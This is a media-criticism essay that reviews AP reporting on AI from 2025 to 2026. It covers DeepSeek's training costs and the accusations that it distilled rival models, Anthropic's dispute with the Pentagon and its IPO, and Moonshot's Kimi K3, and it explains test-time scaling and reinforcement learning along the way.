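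In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk after R1 came out, Amodei discussed how readily DeepSeek generated information about bioweapons. The complaint came from a rival and needs checking, and Heim or Allen would have been good people to ask about it. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek expanded its own account of R1's safety in September 2025, after comments from the scientists who reviewed its paper for the journal Nature.

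### What test-time scaling means

The second mistake is in the section on how R1 works. Nvidia had called R1 a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which O'Brien explains as when models "effectively show their train of thought, and then use that for further training". But test-time scaling means using more computation when a finished model answers a question, and it involves no further training.

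A model can do this by writing more intermediate steps, or by attempting a question several times and choosing the most common answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, gives an example of the second method. R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, scored 77.9% on a mathematics competition when it answered each problem once. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers, the score rose to 86.7% with no change to the model's weights.

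Training is what changes the weights. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program could check the answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for following a set format.) DeepSeek then scored each attempt against the others:

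score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. Nobody has to grade the intermediate steps or supply a worked solution.

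During this training, R1-Zero's score on the competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and included more checking, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either directly. DeepSeek added further training stages for R1, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

R1 did learn from its own attempts, as O'Brien wrote, but he attached that description to the wrong term. Heim's comment in the next paragraph, "It's just thinking out loud, basically", is a better guide to what the term means.

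The difference matters for the stock market story because a model that generates long reasoning needs more computing power for every answer, so cheaper training might not reduce the demand for chips. Nvidia made this argument in the statement that AP quoted. The full text, in TechRadar's *Nvidia calls DeepSeek an 'excellent AI advancement'*, includes the sentence "Inference requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs". Inference means running a trained model, and GPUs are the chips. AP used Nvidia's praise for DeepSeek and its assurance about export controls but left that sentence out. Nvidia had an obvious interest in making the argument, but it was also one of the best arguments against the panic AP was trying to calm.

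Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the argument the next month. Nolan (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* that the stock had by then recovered most of its losses.

### Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT?

Two days after the explainer, AP covered a less flattering explanation for DeepSeek's success. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", reported O'Brien and Chan (2025), in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*

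To distill a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains a new model to answer the same way. The new model picks up some of the older one's abilities at much lower cost. The technique is common and often uncontroversial. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, and published the results. It also distilled reasoning from an R1-series model into V3. The accusation was that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid.

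O'Brien and Chan write in their second paragraph that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence. This is the most important fact in the story, and few outlets would cut it from so near the top. OpenAI's statement accused companies based in China of "constantly" trying to distill American models, but did not name DeepSeek. OpenAI also declined to give Fortune any details of its evidence (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). Sacks was less certain elsewhere in the same interview. Asked whether intellectual property had been stolen, he answered, "Well, it's possible" (The Nightly, *Trump's crypto tsar says IP theft possible in DeepSeek's shock rise*).

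The story also reports that news organizations and authors were suing OpenAI for copyright theft. A later version adds comments from Lutz Finger, a technology investor who lectures at Cornell University. He called it "ironic — or even hypocritical" for big technology companies to complain, since training ChatGPT on news articles had also violated publishers' terms. Finger thought DeepSeek had probably used distillation but that it would be hard to prove.

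AP had a financial tie to OpenAI, which made the accusation, so the story needed a disclosure line. The line appears at the end of the early version, *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT?* (Associated Press, 2025). AP kept it in the later version, but it is missing from the Lincoln Daily News copy that carries the reporters' byline. The text doesn't favor OpenAI. The reporters point out that the company's accusation came without evidence and that others were accusing OpenAI of much the same thing.

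Allen made the most specific case against DeepSeek. Users had noticed that its model tended to identify itself as ChatGPT. Allen said the most likely reason was that DeepSeek had harvested "millions of chat interactions with ChatGPT" and fed them directly into its training data. O'Brien and Chan cautioned that a model calling itself ChatGPT is not necessarily a sign of theft, because chatbots are prone to fabricating information.

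Their caution is right, but their reason is weak. Fabrication can explain why a model gets its own name wrong, but not why the wrong name kept being ChatGPT. The pattern is decent evidence that DeepSeek's training data included text from or about ChatGPT. It is much weaker evidence of how the text got there, because by 2024 people had posted a great deal of ChatGPT's output on the web. A company could end up with a model that calls itself ChatGPT either by deliberately harvesting conversations or by simply collecting web pages.

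Allen also argued that DeepSeek kept its training data secret for the "obvious reason" that it had harvested ChatGPT. But the large American companies, including those that publish weights, also keep their training data secret, so DeepSeek's secrecy is weak evidence for his claim.

DeepSeek gave its account in September 2025, in a supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. It wrote that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the "cooldown", a late phase of V3's initial training. It also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American.

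These denials are narrower than Allen's accusation, which was about ordinary chat conversations, and outsiders can't check them without the data. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but other laboratories' results with DeepSeek's method suggested to him that it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. This makes copying a less likely explanation for R1's reasoning, but it doesn't show whether V3 learned some of its conversational habits from ChatGPT.

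### The $5.6 million figure

The explainer had mentioned only "a fraction of the cost". The January 29 story reported that DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, the number that had startled Wall Street.

The number comes from a calculation in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, took 2.664 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 GPU hours, and the final training that turned it into a usable assistant took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total of 2.788 million hours would cost $5.576 million.

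DeepSeek ran the training on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the $5.576 million is an estimate of what the chip time was worth, not an amount anyone paid. According to the paper, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data.

The number is believable as an estimate of the final training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million GPU hours. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, took 2.1 million hours on the more powerful H100, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

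O'Brien and Chan called DeepSeek's $5.6 million "stunningly low" beside the billions of dollars that had gone into ChatGPT and its main competitors. AP's comparison is flawed because the $5.6 million covers one training run, while the billions cover much more. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other research, which DeepSeek's figure excludes.

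Comparing one training run with another gives a smaller gap:

- Meta's Llama 3.1, in its largest version, took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, or about 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse performance, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost Anthropic "a few $10M's" to train, Amodei wrote.
- OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that training his company's foundation model had cost "much more" than $100 million, as the report on CTV News recalled.

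These suggest that V3 was cheaper by a factor of perhaps five to twenty. AP's comparison implies a factor of several hundred. Amodei argued that even the real gap was roughly what one should expect, because he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had fallen by about three quarters in a year. He had reason to play down a competitor, but he took DeepSeek's number at face value and objected only to the comparison. He also cited a report, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. If so, the company's total spending was far closer to that of its American rivals.

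Right after the comparison, O'Brien and Chan wrote that the $5.6 million covered only training and not earlier research and experiments. This caveat is accurate and prominent, and it is more than many readers would have got elsewhere that week. But readers learn only that DeepSeek's number leaves out research, not that the billions include it, so they could still conclude that DeepSeek had done the same job for a tiny fraction of the price. O'Brien and Chan could have added Altman's remark about $100 million, which was already public, in one sentence.

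They also mentioned that High-Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of, had said in 2022 that it owned 10,000 more powerful Nvidia chips. DeepSeek later acknowledged in the Nature supplement that it had used chips of that type, the A100, for early experiments on a smaller model before it trained R1.

The supplement also put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, based on 147,000 GPU hours at $2 an hour. Reuters reported this as the cost of training R1 and compared it with Altman's $100 million figure, without mentioning that R1 was built on V3. Including V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes research costs. O'Brien and Chan had handled the same problem better in January, on a much tighter deadline.

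### What the companies spent next

DeepSeek's low costs did not lead American companies to cut back. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and estimates that industry investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Trump's prediction that companies would spend less was wrong. Amodei argued in January 2025 that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on training better models, and so far he has been right.

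O'Brien's question was still a reasonable one. He wrote that DeepSeek's success, if real, called the planned spending into question, and companies can keep spending heavily even when it is unwise. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, as Epoch AI points out, a competitor that learns from the leaders could get the same results for much less. It could distill their models, read their papers or hire their staff. The leading companies would then be paying for discoveries that their rivals could use almost for free.

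## Anthropic's rise and a second Chinese surprise, 2026

Anthropic was one of the companies paying for those discoveries. On February 12, 2026, it announced that it had raised another $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In his story on the deal, which Fortune posted the next morning, O'Brien grouped Anthropic with OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX as the three biggest companies that might go public that year.

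O'Brien mentions safety in only one sentence, where he writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised "a clearer focus on the safety" of AGI, which both Anthropic and OpenAI aimed to build. In the next sentence he reports that Anthropic had just announced a $20 million organization to influence AI regulation. The pairing is useful, but O'Brien doesn't report which rules the organization wants, so readers can't tell whether they would make AI safer, help Anthropic against its competitors, or both. The only outsider he quotes, Angelo Bochanis of Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches stock offerings, talks about investors.

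O'Brien covers the finances in more detail. Anthropic was still unprofitable and expected sales of $14 billion over the next year. Part of the new funding came from Nvidia and Microsoft, under a deal that would eventually commit Anthropic to buying about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. He also names Google as a major backer. AP had licensing deals with both Anthropic's main rival and one of Anthropic's investors, and Fortune's copy does not disclose either deal.

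### The Pentagon dispute

Two weeks later, Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer in a dispute over safety restrictions. The company had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025. It refused to let the military use its chatbot, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use and set a deadline of Friday, February 27. Amodei replied that he "cannot in good conscience" agree, according to a story that Fortune credited to O'Brien and his AP colleague Konstantin Toropin.

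Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He said current AI systems were not reliable enough to power weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance laws did not account for what AI can do, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Engineers can test the claim about reliability, while the objection to surveillance concerns civil liberties and would apply even if Claude worked perfectly.

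Just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Orders all Federal Agencies to Phase Out Use of Anthropic Technology* (2026), an early AP copy, went up at 4:46 p.m. New York time. At 7:10 p.m., PBS posted a fuller version, O'Brien and Toropin's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* (2026), which added that the government had imposed "other major penalties". Its text describes a clash over "AI safeguards", while the Philadelphia Inquirer copy, *Trump orders all federal agencies to phase out use of Anthropic technology* (2026), uses "AI safety". "Safeguards" is the better word because half of the dispute was about surveillance.

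The contract was small for a company expecting $14 billion in sales. But the order covered every agency, and the administration also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that could drive away defense contractors too. Amodei had kept to his position under a deadline, which is better evidence that he meant it than the promise O'Brien had reported two weeks earlier, though it doesn't show that he was right about the weapons.

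O'Brien took up that question within days. In *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, he wrote that the dispute had led more people to suspect that chatbots "just aren't capable enough for acts of war". The subheading in The Philadelphia Inquirer adds that some experts were frustrated by years of industry marketing that had persuaded the government to use the technology for high-stakes tasks. This outside judgment, missing from the valuation story, supports Amodei on reliability. But it's awkward for his company, which in late 2024 became the first major AI laboratory to make a deal for work on classified military networks.

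O'Brien reports in his second paragraph that Claude passed ChatGPT in American phone app downloads for the first time that week, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. The firm saw this as a sign that consumers were siding with Anthropic, and Amodei's warning that AI was too unreliable for weapons had apparently helped draw them to Claude.

The administration had announced the supply chain designation on February 27, according to WTOP's copy of the same story. The Pentagon then made it official, and Fortune ran O'Brien and Toropin's report about the move on March 6. Later that month, a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation.

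### Mythos and the stock market filing

In a story Fortune ran on April 17, Josh Boak and O'Brien reported that Trump's chief of staff would meet Amodei about Mythos, a new Anthropic model. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Anthropic had said that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical software, and had limited access to selected partners.

Fortune's headline presents it as fact that Mythos is "dangerous." The main source for that was Anthropic, which also advertises the model's power by calling it too dangerous for general release. The restriction makes the claim harder to check because few outsiders can try the model. The meeting suggests that officials took the warning seriously, even though Trump had recently ordered agencies to drop the company. But officials can worry about a model they haven't tested, so their concern doesn't confirm that Mythos is dangerous.

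O'Brien reported in May that Google had caught hackers using AI to break into computers. This gives the general worry some support, since an actual attack is stronger evidence than a company's description of its own model. But Google sells AI and has invested heavily in Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral source.

On June 1 Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A $65 billion funding round the week before had valued it at $965 billion, about two and a half times the February figure. The first version of the story, by O'Brien, in *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing*, is a few paragraphs long and quotes only the company. (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution published it with a newsroom message still attached: "Hi, can I get a filer for this pls".)

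The longer version, *Top analyst sees 'opening of the floodgates for the IPO market'* (O'Brien, 2026), includes three outside sources who are useful on the finances: Patrick Corrigan, a Notre Dame law professor who studies IPOs, and the analysts Dan Ives and Tim Law. Corrigan compares the moment to the dot-com boom, when Amazon did well and other companies infamously failed, and asks whether the share price will match AI's actual effect on the economy. O'Brien also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all losing more money than they made.

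Neither version includes a safety claim, not even February's single sentence. Law says the funding may let the industry "complete the final sprint toward AGI". Amodei's promise had been about that technology, but nobody in the story asks whether a sprint is a good idea. Corrigan would have been a good person to ask whether public shareholders could push Anthropic to give up limits like the ones it had just defended against the Pentagon.

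This is partly excusable, because the filing was confidential, which left O'Brien with no prospectus to examine, and he covered regulation separately. On the same day as the longer IPO story, Fortune ran his report that Trump had signed an order on AI after calling off an earlier one in May.

Days after the filing, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of its code, and a co-founder wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, according to Semafor. O'Brien could not have known this on June 1, but the IPO story gave readers no idea that Anthropic's plan to raise money from the public to grow faster could conflict with its view that the industry might need to slow down.

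### Kimi K3

On July 16 Moonshot, a startup in Beijing, introduced a large language model called Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model yet, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. In AP's story, O'Brien (2026) wrote that K3 had taken the American tech industry "by surprise" and appeared to be catching up to the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Fortune's July 18 copy of the story has his byline, but Newsday ran the full text without one.

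O'Brien first quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of Arena, a platform for evaluating AI systems, who called K3 possibly "the single biggest release of the year". O'Brien rightly softens the rest of the remark, paraphrasing it as saying that this was a moment when open Chinese models "are surpassing" closed American ones. The original post, which allende2001 copied to a forum, called this "the moment" that such models "have surpassed US models".

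He supports the remark with one result, K3's first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that people see and use. K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable there and placed 17 spots above Moonshot's previous model. The jump is impressive, but it is little evidence of how K3 handles scientific research or a long office task. Better evidence of its overall standing was already available. Fortune (2026) had reported on July 17 that Moonshot's own tests consistently put K3 among the top three models, so even those tests did not put it first across the board. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned on the day of the launch that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 did real work.

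Axios also reported that Moonshot would not release K3's weights until July 27. O'Brien omits this and treats K3 as an "open-source" model, although nobody outside Moonshot could yet examine or alter it.

O'Brien also quotes a dissenter, the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after DeepSeek's release in early 2025. Moorhead thought K3 could help parts of the AI industry but threaten the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. O'Brien cites Bank of America analysts as saying that K3 was the most expensive Chinese model so far, but half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune turned this into a headline about a model "just as good and half the price", although O'Brien had written only that K3 appeared to be catching up.

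O'Brien writes in his own voice that it was "not likely a coincidence" that K3 came out shortly before China's president, Xi Jinping, opened an AI conference in Shanghai. He was more careful in 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and he attributed a similar suspicion to a named analyst. The timing is suggestive, but a company might also choose that week because the industry would be paying attention.

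The story mentions the danger of releasing such a model only in half of its last sentence, where unnamed critics warn of "safety and security dangers". This is brief for a reporter who had spent most of a 2023 story on the argument over publishing weights, and odd so soon after Mythos. If K3 was close to Anthropic's best models, obvious questions were whether it could also find and exploit software flaws, and what would happen once anyone could download it. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos, Moonshot would be unable to control who used K3 after July 27.

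### The distillation accusation

In February Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of running campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities" by distillation, which means training their models on Claude's outputs. O'Brien reports the accusation in the K3 story, along with Beijing's response that such claims are "groundless". He adds that Anthropic conceded distillation can be legitimate but objected to competitors using it to gain abilities in "a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently.

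As quoted, that is a complaint about competition, and O'Brien presents it only as that. But he doesn't indicate what evidence Anthropic had. In the 2025 story about DeepSeek, he and Kelvin Chan said near the top that nobody had disclosed any. The denial comes from the Chinese government, and the story includes no response from Moonshot. The accusation was five months old, so it couldn't have been about K3.

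O'Brien then writes that "it can go both ways". Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged basing one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5 model. SpaceX was planning to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The example usefully shows that American companies were also saving money by building on Chinese work. But the two cases aren't equivalent, because Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, while Anthropic had not agreed to let competitors train on Claude.

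### The follow-up

On July 27, AP published a longer story by Chan Ho-Him and O'Brien about Americans who were switching to Chinese models. The Journal's headline, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, is more restrained than Fortune's, *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026).

Angelopoulos appears again, now saying that Chinese models lag American leaders across their "overall, full-range capabilities". Part of the change is in what he was assessing. His comment in the first story was a social media reaction, made within hours, to one coding ranking, while here he was judging everything the models do after ten more days of use and testing. The two assessments are compatible, since K3 could top the coding ranking and still be behind overall. But neither his original post nor O'Brien's paraphrase of it was limited to coding. The second story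 in effect corrects the first, but Chan and O'Brien don't tell readers that Angelopoulos had seemed to say the opposite ten days before.

The follow-up is the better story because it relies on users and data. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, had switched to K3 for many everyday tasks because it "seems snappier" than Fable. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, said that more than 90% of people don't need Anthropic's best models and just want something "good enough". The five most popular models over the past month on OpenRouter, which tracks AI model use, were all Chinese. Kimi had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after K3's release. Only about 86,000 of those, or roughly 9%, were in the United States, where the app's audience was growing quickly from a small base.

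Meinhold, who used DeepSeek, compares "a handful of cents" per million tokens of output with $30 to $50 for American models. The saving with K3 was much smaller, since it cost half as much as OpenAI's model.

The distillation charge became more specific on July 22, when the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build K3 from Fable. Chan and O'Brien note that these methods were not necessarily illegal. According to Angelopoulos's post, Fable was released only six weeks before K3, and Chan and O'Brien report that American export controls kept Fable and Mythos offline for more than two of those weeks, so Moonshot would have had perhaps four weeks of public access to Fable. That is long enough to collect answers for the last stages of training, but probably not to build most of a model this large from them.

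Those export controls are also the closest the follow-up comes to discussing safety. Chan and O'Brien present them as having helped China, because the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model soon after they took effect. Angelopoulos says that restricting an American model "can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor". He may well be right, but the story never explains what danger the government meant to reduce by restricting the models, so readers can't weigh that danger against the harm to American companies.

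Neither copy of the follow-up has AP's disclosure line about OpenAI, though the story discusses OpenAI and its competitors throughout. AP probably left the line off, since both copies end with the reporters' credits, which an outlet trimming the story from the bottom would also have cut.

### Was K3 a surprise?

The Verge's *America needs to stop getting shocked by Chinese AI* criticized the reaction to K3 and another Chinese model announced the same week. It called the response "swift and predictable", with wobbling markets and talk of arms races and wake-up calls. Its examples included AP's headline about the American tech industry being taken by surprise and Bloomberg's description of K3 as a "surprise breakthrough".

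The criticism is fair as applied to the headline and to O'Brien's first sentence, which uses the same phrase. That sentence also calls K3 "the latest sign" that Chinese startups were worrying American companies, and the latest in a series is hard to call a surprise. O'Brien further weakens the framing by reporting that developers around the world were already using GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, and by quoting Moorhead on the overreaction. No executive at an American AI company says in the story that K3 was a surprise.

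The market reaction was also milder than in 2025, when DeepSeek caused Nvidia's shares to fall 17% in a day. The Nasdaq index fell 1.4% that Friday, and MarketWatch said K3 had added to a selloff already under way in technology stocks.

O'Brien could have defended a narrower claim. Many people expected Chinese models to keep improving, but most of them would not have guessed that one would so quickly rise 17 places in a ranking and finish above a model only six weeks old. The Verge mostly objects to reflexively treating each Chinese release as a new shock, and the rest of O'Brien's article, after the opening, contains good reasons not to.

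### After July

The follow-up is O'Brien's last story on Fortune's list for 2026. Copies of the list from August 19 and November 23 suggest that Fortune added nothing by him in between. The likely reason is a fellowship that was due to start in August. In April the Knight Science Journalism Program (2026) at MIT named him one of its fellows for 2026-27, noting that he had covered AI and robotics for AP since 2017.

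Other AP reporters therefore covered a busy autumn for Anthropic. On September 9, Huamani (2026) reported the resignation of a researcher who thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Three days later, Amodei called for slower development, arguing that an extra year or two of safety work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". The AP report, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), names no reporter.

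Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors on November 10, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, about three months after O'Brien's fellowship was due to start.
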